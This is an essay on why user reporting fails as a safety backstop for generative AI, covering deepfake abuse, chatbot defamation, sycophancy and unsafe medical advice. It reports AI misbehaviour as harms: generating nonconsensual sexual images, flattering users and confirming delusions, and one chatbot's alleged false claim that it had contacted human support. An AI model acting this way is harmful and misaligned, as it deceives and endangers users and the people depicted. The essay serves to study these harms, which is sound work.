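# Why user reporting fails as a safety backstop for generative models

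## What user reporting is and what a safety backstop has to do

User reporting is a safeguard that works after someone has come across harmful content. That person complains to a company, a hotline or an authority, and someone there decides what to do. Social networks have long depended on it. Companies that run generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, have adopted it too, usually as a button or a web form. User reporting becomes a safety backstop when it is the last safeguard between a harmful output and the person it hurts, and it then has to catch whatever the earlier ones missed.

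Suppose a boy copies a classmate's photograph from her social media page, uploads it to an AI image tool and asks for a nude picture of her. The model does not refuse, and no automatic check blocks the picture it makes. The only safeguard left is a report button next to the image, which at that moment only the boy can press.

Classmates often make such images, according to *Generative AI*, a page by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child exploitation in the United States. In Edmonton, Canada, two boys face charges after someone used AI to make exploitative images of girls at a school, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Boys charged after exploitative images of girls at Edmonton school created* (2026).

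*Three Tennessee teenagers are suing Elon Musk's xAI* (Loller, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Musk's AI company. One of the girls learned from an anonymous alert in December 2025 that someone was distributing sexual images of her. The plaintiffs allege that the distributor knew her, had altered a homecoming photograph and a yearbook picture, and had made images of at least 18 other girls. The complaint also mentions a link to a server on Discord, a chat platform, where she recognised many of the others from her school (*Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk's xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images*, Mother Jones, 2026). He allegedly used a separate app that had bought access to xAI's model. Once she knew, there were at least four places to complain: the app's maker; xAI, as the provider (the company that runs the model); Discord, as a host platform (a service where people post or share content); and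 the police, who arrested him later that month.

### Where a report can go

The most direct way to report content is to flag it inside the product. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, a user taps the thumbs-down sign under a message, selects an issue and picks "Safety or Legal concern". Because the flag is in the conversation, the person best placed to use it is the one who typed the prompt. Shared conversations are an exception. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, anyone with the link can report one without signing in. OpenAI also has a public form, *Report Content*. There, the company asks for web addresses if the complainant has them, though a picture sent from phone to phone has none, and warns that it may be unable to act without enough information.

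Some providers take complaints from the depicted person, meaning the real person an output shows or describes. Google has a form for people who believe someone used its Gemini app to make or alter an image or video of them without consent. The complainant must be at least 18, hold a personal Google account, pass a selfie check and upload the offending file. The process stops if Google's software classifies the file as not made by Google's AI. A fifteen-year-old therefore cannot use the form, and neither can an adult who has heard about a picture but does not have a copy.

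A removal request goes to the host platform instead. Civitai, a large site for AI-generated images and the models that make them, lets customers offer payment for content they want through a feature called Bounties. Some bounties that ask for a real person's likeness carry a notice through which that person can request the bounty's removal. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 bounties and found 323 that asked for deepfakes, meaning synthetic media of identifiable real people. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the 299 non-explicit requests but only 58.3% of the 24 explicit ones. Although the explicit sample is small, the notice was missing more often from the requests that the people depicted had most reason to want removed.

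Hotlines are separate from both providers and host platforms. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain manually assess reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images or videos of children. IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From* gives a total of 451,210 reports for 2025, which includes reports from the public and partner organisations and what analysts found through their own searches. Only 2,078 of these, less than half of one per cent, came through reporting services for children, according to IWF's *Types of Reports*.

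The American equivalent is NCMEC's CyberTipline, which passes the reports it receives to law enforcement. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). This total also mixes sources, because the line accepts reports from both the public and online services (NCMEC, *2025 CyberTipline Report*). Neither total is good evidence of how often people who saw something complained about it.

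Providers have tended to publish little about any of these routes. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, read the policies of 14 AI tools from US companies in late 2024. Six mentioned a channel for copyright complaints, and five explained how users could report problematic output in general. These counts may understate what companies offer, since a tool can have a thumbs-down button that its policies never mention. But someone whose face appears in a generated image, and who has never used the tool, can rely only on the published policy to find out how to report it.

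### What app stores require

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy applies to apps on Google Play, the company's store for Android apps. An app that generates content with AI must let users report or flag offensive content to the developer without leaving the app, and developers should use those reports to inform their filtering and moderation. According to Google's guidance, the rule covers chatbots, image generators and apps that make voice or video recordings of real people. It doesn't cover apps that only host AI content. In the classmate's case, the rule would cover the app that made the picture but not a plain messaging app the boy used to send it on.

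Google does not treat the reporting button as sufficient. The same policy requires developers to prevent the generation of prohibited content. Aquino (August 2026), a trust and safety director at Google, sets out the company's expectations in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*. He tells developers to keep proof that their models reject requests for explicit edits of photographs, and to add their own checks on prompts and outputs instead of relying on the model's built-in filters. He lists user feedback as one signal for adjusting those checks.

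Other stores have different requirements. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require any app with user-generated content to have a filter, a way to report offensive content with timely responses, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. Microsoft (2025) asks for a reporting tool "and/or" a method of proactive detection in games where players can show content to one another, so a developer can comply with a report button alone. Valve, which runs the games store Steam, comes closest to using reports as a backstop in the strict sense. According to PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*, developers must tell Valve what guardrails they have put on AI that generates content during play, and players can report illegal content that they think those guardrails should have caught.

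These requirements call for a reporting feature and, in Apple's case, prompt responses. They don't address how much the feature catches, which depends on what a report is for.

### What a report can accomplish, and for whom

A report may lead a company to remove one item, stop one account, or discover a fault in the model. The classmate will want the picture gone, and removal deletes it from the service that received her complaint, but not from the phones of people who saved it. Stopping the account keeps the boy from making more. To stop the account, the provider has to connect the picture to whoever requested it, which is much easier with a generation log, the provider's stored record of prompts, outputs, accounts and times. Correcting a fault in the model protects people the boy has never met, if the correction works.

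A single channel often serves only one of these purposes. A likeness complaint to Google can lead the company to block or restrict the account that made the image, but Google tells complainants that they cannot use the form to request removal. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* is mostly about faults. A user who files a report gives the company the right to read the prompt and the answer so that it can keep its services from generating such content again. The girl in the example could complete either procedure correctly, and the picture could still be online.

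Who is hurt matters as much, because it determines who is able to complain. Sometimes it is the user, as when a chatbot encourages someone to harm himself. He can report the response, but he may believe what he has just read. Sometimes it is someone the output depicts or describes, like the classmate, or a man whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal in answer to a stranger's question. Neither of them is in the conversation. Sometimes it is the public, as with the deceptive election material that Google lists among its examples of violations. Many people may see that material, but none of them has a particular reason to report it.

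A backstop has to work for all of these people, in the cases that earlier safeguards let through. The usual earlier safeguard is ex ante filtering, which automatically checks prompts and outputs and blocks harmful ones before delivery. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated checks on prompts, the model's answers and uploaded files. Unlike user reporting, filtering doesn't depend on someone taking offence.

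### The chain from output to action

For a report to have any effect, four things must happen in order. Someone who would object has to see the output, recognise it as harmful and report it, and then the recipient has to act. Coverage, the share of all harmful outputs that a safeguard catches, is therefore a product:

coverage = P(seen by someone who would object) × P(recognised as harmful, if seen) × P(reported, if recognised) × P(acted on, if reported)

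Each factor is conditional on the one before, which makes the formula exact but restricts which numbers can go into it. For instance, a survey may measure the share of people aware of an abuse who report it. That rate counts people, and only those who already know of the abuse, so it cannot be used as the share of all harmful outputs that somebody reports.

Nobody has measured all four factors for one product. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are is limited. The following numbers are invented only to illustrate the arithmetic. A provider's model produces 10 million outputs, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the four factors are 0.3, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6.

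| Step | Chance, given the step before | Harmful outputs left in the chain | Final catch if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by someone who would object | 0.3 | 3,000 | 480 |
| Recognised as harmful | 0.8 | 2,400 | 180 |
| Reported | 0.1 | 240 | 1,440 |
| Acted on | 0.6 | 144 | 240 |

Coverage is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0144, or 1.44%. Reporting catches 144 of 10,000 harmful outputs and misses the other 9,856. None of the factors looks implausible by itself, and two of them are above 0.5.

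The last column shows where effort would help. A company that hired enough moderators to act on every report would catch 240 harmful outputs, up from 144. If instead everyone who recognised a harmful output reported it, the company would catch 1,440, although more outputs are lost earlier, when 7,000 never reach anyone who would object.

Coverage can never exceed the smallest factor. Suppose the harmful outputs are mostly private images like the boy's, and only 1 in 100 reaches someone who would object. Even if that person always recognises the image, reports it and gets a result, coverage is still 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 outputs. With the later factors at their original values, it is 0.048%, or about five outputs.

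Independent safeguards combine in the opposite way. Two filters that each catch half of all harmful outputs, and whose misses are unrelated, together catch three quarters, because an output has to get past both. A chain that needs two steps to work, each of which works half the time, succeeds only a quarter of the time.

Coverage per output is a fair measure of how well reporting removes items, but it understates how well reporting does its other jobs. If one account makes 50 harmful images, each with a 1.44% chance of leading to action, the chance that at least one does is about 52%, assuming the cases are independent (they often are not, since the same few friends may see all 50). If a single fault in the model causes 1,000 of the harmful outputs, the provider can expect about 24 reports, which may be enough for an engineer to find the problem but do little for the people in the other 976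 images.

A provider would struggle to notice any of this from its own records of complaints. It would have received 240 valid reports and acted on 144 of them, a respectable 60%. If one in every 10,000 harmless outputs drew a complaint, it would also have received 999 mistaken reports, about four for each valid one. The 9,760 harmful outputs that nobody reported would not appear in those records.

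## Why the people depicted often never see the content

A generative model delivers its output to the user who typed the prompt. If the output is a picture of someone else, or a false statement about her, she is the person most likely to object, but she doesn't receive it. The first factor in the chain, the chance that a harmful output reaches someone who would object, therefore depends mostly on what the user does with it.

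### Who can see an output, and who would mind

The user may never share the content. The boy in the earlier example could make the picture, look at it and close the app. He would be the only person who had seen it, and since he asked for it, he would have no reason to report it. The app's maker may have software or staff that would notice the picture, but the session will produce no user report.

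If a user sends the content to a group chat, a dozen people may see it. But they are his friends, and some may have asked for it, so they are unlikely to tell the person depicted. Only one uneasy member needs to do so, however, and the anonymous alert that reached the Tennessee plaintiff presumably came from someone like that.

Closed groups can also grow large without the people in the pictures seeing any of the content. In May 2024, South Korean media reported on networks of chat rooms on Telegram, a messaging app, where people from the same community or institution gathered material on their peers and generated sexual images of them. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) traces digital sexual violence in the country back to the 1990s and argues that it has become harder and harder for victims to perceive. This is an interpretation based on news coverage, legal documents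 and earlier research, not on a count of victims who did or didn't know. One figure in the paper supports it, which is that victims turned up in more than 500 South Korean schools once the chat rooms came to light. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of nearly 90 schools, across 28 countries, that have reported students making such images of classmates since 2023. The two figures come from different methods, so the exact ratio means little, but the exposure of chat rooms in one country turned up several times as many schools as years of separate incident reports.

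Forums for sexual deepfakes have large audiences, but people visit them to see the images. MrDeepFakes, for years the largest such site, collected over a billion views between 2016 and 2023, according to Ding and Suresh's *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025). They count more than 50 such sites. A woman who suspected that one of these sites had images of her would have to work out which, and might then have to register, pay or read a foreign language.

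Moderation on one site can push material to less visible ones. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that after Reddit banned a deepfake community with over 90,000 subscribers in 2018, many of its members moved to MrDeepFakes. The ban presumably made the images harder for casual viewers to find and so left fewer outsiders in the audience to complain.

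A post on an open social network has the best chance of reaching the depicted person, because people who weren't looking for such images may come across it. But on services where blocking an account hides posts from it, the poster can block her while her classmates still see the picture. She then has to rely on somebody telling her. Kylie Brewer learned from other people in January 2026, according to 404 Media's *'The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt'*. A stranger on TikTok told her that someone had opened a page in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site, and a friend wrote that fake pictures of her seemed to be going around.

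The following numbers are invented to show how these places combine. In the earlier example, 7,000 of 10,000 harmful outputs never reached anyone who would object, and the other 3,000 all did. This example assumes that the 7,000 are pictures that never left a private session, and that each of the other 3,000 was less than certain to reach someone who would object.

| Where the output sits | Who can see it | Harmful outputs | Chance that an objector sees it | Seen by an objector |
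|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private session | The user who asked for it | 7,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed chat group | Invited members | 2,000 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Deepfake forum | Registered or paying members | 600 | 0.10 | 60 |
| Public post | Anyone the poster has not blocked | 400 | 0.80 | 320 |

Someone who would object now sees only 480 of the 10,000 outputs, so the first factor falls from 0.3 to 0.048. With the later factors unchanged, coverage drops from 1.44% to 0.23%. Publicly posted outputs are 4% of the total but two thirds of what objectors see, so a company that relies on complaints to learn about its model's harms will mostly learn about public posts.

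The same bias probably affects which scandals become famous. Ding and colleagues describe how people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to generate sexualised images of women and girls directly in the comment section of X. 404 Media puts the total at about three million sexualised images between the last week of 2025 and the first week of 2026. Not all of them were necessarily public, but enough were to cause an outcry. An app that shows each image only to the customer who requested it could produce just as many without causing an outcry.

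### What leaks and forums reveal

A security failure sometimes exposes what such an app has stored. Secret Desires, an erotic chatbot and image generator, left nearly two million images and videos in publicly accessible cloud storage, according to Mashable's *'Spicy' AI chatbot and image generator left millions of photos exposed* (2025), which draws on an investigation by 404 Media. Many of the files showed private citizens, and the storage also held women's names, workplaces and universities. 404 Media's *A Massive Breach Reveals the Truth Behind 'Secret Desires AI'* describes how users uploaded pictures of ordinary women, including yearbook photographs, to make AI pornography.

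The women had no account with the service, no link to the files and no reason to suspect that either existed. The two million exposed files included source photographs as well as generated images, and not every file showed a real person, so the total is not a count of abusive outputs. The leak is evidence that there is a lot of hidden material about ordinary women, but it is weaker evidence of how much.

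Two other leaks exposed users' prompts. Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* describes a breach at MyLovely.AI that revealed explicit prompts and links to the resulting images (many tied to user IDs). In data stolen from a similar site, Muah.ai, reporters found many users trying to generate child abuse material (404 Media's *Hacked 'AI Girlfriend' Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*). These prompts are weaker evidence about real victims because some may have described invented characters. All three leaks also come from sexual chatbot services with poor security, and the mix of requests at a general-purpose chatbot could be very different.

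Forums are easier to study because anyone can read them. Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 comments from a long-running series of threads on 4chan, an anonymous message board, between June and November 2025. Of these, 119,418 had an image or video attached, which works out to about 1,700 comments and more than 700 images or videos a day. Everything on 4chan is public, so in principle any woman could check whether she appears there, but she would have to go through hundreds of files every day, many of them presumably sexual pictures of other people. The researchers did not view the images, for ethical reasons, so they could not count how many show real people.

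Researchers also found 156 LoRA files on the forum, aimed at 141 female celebrities. A LoRA is a small add-on that adapts an image model, here to reproduce a particular person. Anyone who downloads one can make as many pictures of that person as they like, but only the file appears on the forum. On Reddit, the researchers found links to 54 commercial "nudification" apps, whose customers also get their pictures in private. Members shared files and instructions through the messaging apps Telegram and Session, where the exchange is completely out of public view.

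### Why victim surveys miss people

Brewer and the Tennessee plaintiff both found out because a third person told them, and their stories are public only because that happened. Surveys also miss victims who don't know about the images. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in 10 countries about sexual deepfakes, and 2.2% of them, or roughly 350 people, said they had been victims. Someone who didn't know that a stranger's account held such a picture of them would have truthfully answered no.

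Leaving aside mistaken answers, the relation is simple:

reported victimisation = actual victimisation × share of victims who know

If every victim knows about the content, the true rate is 2.2%. If half of them know, it is 4.4%, and if one in ten knows, it is 22%. Nobody has measured the share who know, and it can't be measured by surveying victims. If even 1% of respondents misread the question or clicked carelessly, they could account for a good part of the 2.2%. The true rate could therefore be somewhat lower than reported, although there is much more room for it to be higher. The survey is also nearly three years old, and image tools have become better and easier to use since.

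People who make such images know about them, so their answers offer another way to estimate the number of victims. In the same survey, 1.8% of respondents admitted to perpetration. This figure is probably low as well, because perpetrators have an obvious reason to lie. One person can also have many victims, as the Tennessee complaint alleges. If each admitted perpetrator had targeted just three people whom nobody else targeted, the number of victims would equal 5.4% of the number of respondents. This is only a rough illustration, since several perpetrators may have targeted the same celebrity.

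The same survey also asked about other kinds of image-based sexual abuse, and in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), Umbach, Henry and Beard found that almost a quarter of respondents reported at least one kind. Threats to share images were the most common and digitally altered images the least. The researchers warn that even these high rates may be too low, partly because people may not know that someone took, created or shared an image of them. The undercount should be larger for altered images than for threats, because a threat works only if the victim hears it, while someone can alter a photograph without the person in it ever finding out. Altered images may really be rarer than threats, but they would come last in a survey like this even if they were fairly common.

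### False claims in strangers' conversations

Text is even harder to find, because a chatbot's false statement about someone usually appears in a stranger's conversation with it, with no image to search for and often no web page.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT about himself in August 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. This was false, but the answer correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. The privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority and describes the complaint in *AI hallucinations* (2025). Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the output and believe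 it.

Holmen found ChatGPT's false murder story about him only because he happened to ask it who he was. A neighbour or an employer could have asked the same question earlier and never told him. According to noyb, OpenAI also doesn't comply with the right of access under European data protection law, so people can't check what its systems process about them. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and it no longer repeats the story.

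Asking a chatbot about oneself is a poor check because it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model makes a false accusation in one out of 20 conversations about a certain man. He has a 5% chance of seeing it if he asks once, and still only about a 40% chance if he asks ten times. He also has to think of the right question. James Keene, an author and television producer, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence for murder. A question about his net worth allegedly produced a different answer, that his name "refers to a criminal". No court has yet ruled on whether his allegations are true.

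In December 2025, a First Nation near Halifax confronted the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac with a Google AI Overview that falsely described him as a sex offender, then cancelled his concert, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station. The summary apparently confused him with another man of the same surname. The First Nation later apologised publicly. MacIsaac is suing Google, and no court has tested his claims. He learned of the summary because the hosts told him why they were cancelling. If an organiser had read it and quietly booked another musician, MacIsaac would have lost the concert without learning why.

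In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). Keene, MacIsaac and Starbuck all have public careers, so many people look them up, and some will tell them what they found. Holmen is the only private person among the four, and we can probably learn very little from lawsuits about how often chatbots make false claims about people like him.

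### Ways to bring the content to the person

If the depicted person can't see the content, somebody else might report it for her. That could work in a chat group or under a public post, but not in a private session. It also works better for images of children than for images of adults. A sexual image of a child is abusive regardless of consent, so a stranger knows enough to report it, but a stranger can't tell from a picture whether an adult consented. Ding and Suresh raise the same difficulty about building databases of abusive images of adults.

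Some companies want complaints to come from the depicted person. YouTube's privacy process covers realistic AI-made videos that look or sound like someone, but with few exceptions only that person can complain. The exceptions include children, vulnerable adults, the dead, people without internet access and people with a legal representative, according to Tech.co's *YouTube Now Lets You Report AI-Generated Videos That Look Like You*. The rule stops strangers from using privacy complaints against videos whose subjects have no objection, but it also means that someone who finds a video of a friend has to reach that friend first. Google's form for Gemini images is stricter because the depicted person must also upload the file, and services that block known images by fingerprint need a copy too.

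A woman depicted in generated content can look for it with a face-search engine, which takes a photograph of her and returns web pages that show similar faces. The engine can find her on public pages it has indexed, but not in a chat group, behind a forum's login or in somebody's app. She also has to suspect that the content exists, and to repeat the search every so often. A stalker with a photograph of her can use the same engine to find pages that show her.

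People who enrol in YouTube's likeness detection don't have to keep looking for videos that depict them. A person enrols by submitting a government ID and a short selfie video, which YouTube uses to make a mathematical template of her face. The system then checks each new upload once and lists possible matches for her to review. She can ask for removal, and since August 2026 she can also file a claim that may block a video completely, according to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026). YouTube added voice matching in September (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*).

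Access to YouTube's likeness detection tool has widened quickly. In October 2025 it opened to members of YouTube's programme for paid creators, about four million people according to MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18*. Politicians, journalists and entertainers followed in the spring of 2026, and all adult creators in May. By December anyone with a YouTube account could enrol (Bell (2026), *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection*). TikTok launched its own tool worldwide in November 2026, but only for public figures (CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026)). It notifies politicians and officials who pass an identity check about AI-generated media that uses their likeness, according to Kitson (2026), in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*. These politicians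 and officials already have staff and supporters who watch for such media.

This is a real improvement for someone who has enrolled, because she no longer depends on a friend's message. But it covers only one platform, and only videos uploaded after she joined. YouTube bans pornography, so the most damaging sexual images are likely to be elsewhere. The published rules also require an enrolled person to be over 18, which would exclude the classmate in the example. Matching faces or voices also cannot find a written accusation.

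The system also intrudes on privacy. To find enrolled users, YouTube scans the faces of everyone else in new videos, including children. The company discards those scans immediately and says that the system cannot identify anyone who has not signed up. It keeps enrolled users' face templates and full legal names for up to three years after they last signed in.

Those limits protect privacy, but they also keep the tool from finding people who don't know they need it. To warn the classmate, a company would need a template of her face before anyone had misused it, which means it would need one for almost everybody. To find the boy's picture, the company would have to compare faces inside private sessions and group chats.

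## Why the users who receive harmful outputs seldom report them

In the table above, outputs that stay in a private session have no chance of reaching anyone who would object. That is reasonable for the boy who asked for a nude picture of a classmate, but too pessimistic for text, because a chatbot's user is often the person it harms and can report the output himself. He may still not report it, perhaps because he wanted the output, likes it, can't tell that it is wrong, or is too young or too distressed to complain.

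### Users who asked for the output

Users who report a harmful output they asked for could get into trouble, because the report gives the company evidence against them. Of the 14 tools whose policies Gao and colleagues read, 12 make users liable for what they type and what they generate. Five specifically penalize accounts for generating problematic content.

The same rules may discourage reports from people who asked for something harmless, because image models are unpredictable and an innocent prompt can produce a picture that breaks the rules. Gao and colleagues also analysed 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about six of the tools. One former user of OpenAI's image generator described getting so many undeserved warnings that they became afraid to try things and gave up. Another person waited five months to recover an account. A user who reads such stories might well delete a disturbing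 picture instead of reporting it, although nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Refusals, on the other hand, make people angry enough to complain. For five of the six tools, users complained that moderation blocked harmless prompts, such as a portrait request containing the word "headshot". For all six, they complained that it ignored context, for example by treating violence in a fantasy story as a real threat. Some users praised the blocking of pornography and scams. The researchers found the posts by searching for words like "ban", "block" and "refuse", so we can't tell from their sample whether refusals draw more complaints than harmful outputs do. Only five of the 14 policies described a way to appeal outside the courts.

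### Users who like the output

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, a behaviour known as sycophancy. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for some of its more serious forms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations where the problem hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user showed malicious intent. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales of what the paper calls disempowerment potential: whether a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on their own values. Confirming a delusion counts as severe on the first scale.

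Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, occurring in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. At the rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale. The ratings also measure only the potential effect of a conversation on someone, and the researchers could rarely observe the actual effect.

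To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential on any of the three scales received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave above-average ratings.

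Unlike someone who regrets sending a message, a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy against him doesn't know that something went wrong, and may be grateful to the chatbot for uncovering the conspiracy. ChatGPT puts the safety report behind the thumbs-down sign, so he would never reach the report form.

People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Experiments can fill part of that gap. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports one on hypothetical conflicts between people. Participants rated sycophantic replies about 0.6 points higher for quality, and their stated likelihood of using the model again rose by about 0.8 points. Their willingness to repair the conflict fell by about 1.3 points. Some of the harm in such a case falls on the other person in the conflict,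 who never sees the conversation.

Emotional dependence gives users another reason not to report harmful outputs. Some people in Anthropic's data treated Claude as a husband, wife or soulmate, and were distressed by message limits and the possibility of losing the connection. A complaint might lead the company to change or restrict the companion they are attached to.

Delusions are even harder to catch through user reports, because the user can no longer see the problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The logs were available only because the users or their families had come to regard the experience as harmful. Someone who still believed he had awakened a conscious machine would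 have had no reason to volunteer his logs.

Newer evidence comes from *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), which examines 185 accounts submitted to a support group's website, 95 by users and 90 by relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians who read the accounts found loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised that anything was wrong, in 22% of the users' accounts and 60% of the others. Of the 75 people with loss of insight, 54 appear in the data only because somebody else wrote in. Morrin and colleagues point out that relatives may simply report the more severe cases. The sample is self-selected, so it can't show how common any of this is.

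### How ratings misled OpenAI

Training a model on user approval can do more damage than users' silence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that the company withdrew within days. OpenAI trained the model by scoring several of its answers to each prompt on a mix of reward signals and shifting it towards the answers that scored well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

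OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others looked beneficial individually, but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company says the ratings probably amplified the shift, but not how much of it they caused.

Ratings misled the company again before launch. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to confirm this. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

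Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily make disempowering answers more common. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and helps to score a chatbot's answers during training. They had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, selecting the answers the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of such answers. Training for those other goals may have offset users' taste for agreement, but it did not make disempowering answers much less common.

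### Users who cannot tell that it is wrong

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice usually do so because they don't know the answer. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a physician-led evaluation of 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions. The physicians judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Newer models may do better, but patients would still have to recognise the remaining unsafe answers to report them.

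Users recognise some harmful outputs. Participants in *But it sounded confident* often identified inaccurate advice, but they could miss errors, particularly when a condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. Whether the chatbot phrased its advice confidently or tentatively made little difference, because people tended to rate it as confident anyway.

A doctor could catch an error in AI-generated advice that a patient misses, but only if the patient mentions the advice. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 71 of 115 respondents were at least moderately concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated medical information, yet 90 had never discussed such information with a health professional. Some users discover an error only after it has harmed them, when a report might help other patients but is too late to protect them. *The trust in AI-generated health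 advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromide poisoning after following advice on cutting down on salt.

Programmers are better able to check an answer because they can run the code, but they still rarely use the feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined how 372 developers at Google used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, while software that read their prompts detected negative sentiment in about 7% of turns. When an answer annoyed them, they mostly just told the assistant to fix it.

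Users also can't report failures they don't notice. Insecure code, for example, usually runs. A web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to a database will work for ordinary customers, so the flaw may go unnoticed until an attacker types a database command. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a user may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly incorrect.

Even an expert who reads an answer carefully may not notice that it is biased. Suppose a chatbot advises a woman to ask for a $90,000 salary and a man with the same qualifications to ask for $100,000. Both figures look reasonable, and neither person sees the other's. Someone has to send prompts that differ only in the applicant's sex to discover the difference, and an ordinary user has no reason to do that.

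### Children and people in crisis

A child may not know that a chatbot's behaviour is abnormal, or may not want an adult to read the conversation. In two of the best-known American cases, parents brought the complaint after their child had died. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning and taking his own life. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers role-playing chatbots, after her teenage son killed himself. She described his relationship with a chatbot as emotionally and sexually abusive. Fortune (2025) reports both lawsuits.

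Children sometimes speak for themselves. In the support group's data, 12 of the 95 first-hand accounts came from people under 18, while only one of the 90 second-hand accounts was about a minor. These numbers are small and depend on who found the website. There may be so few second-hand accounts about minors because many parents of affected children don't know what is happening.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an imminent threat to the user's safety, in about 1 in 300 conversations. To report a harmful response, a person in that state would have to interrupt the conversation, find a form and explain what the chatbot had done wrong. They may also think they have already asked for help. One of the complaints in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* came from a chronically ill ChatGPT user in Pennsylvania. According to the complaint,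 the chatbot claimed it had escalated the problem to human support and was contacting them every hour, but later admitted it had contacted nobody. Gizmodo could not verify the account.

### What complaints over-represent

Gizmodo obtained that complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year. Some people couldn't cancel a subscription, and others had paid a fake ChatGPT site. Two had followed bad instructions, which left one with a sick puppy and the other with burnt skin. FedScoop found that the agency's complaints about AI chatbots also covered limits on use and missing customer support. Some concerned mental health, but most of these problems are hard for a customer to miss.

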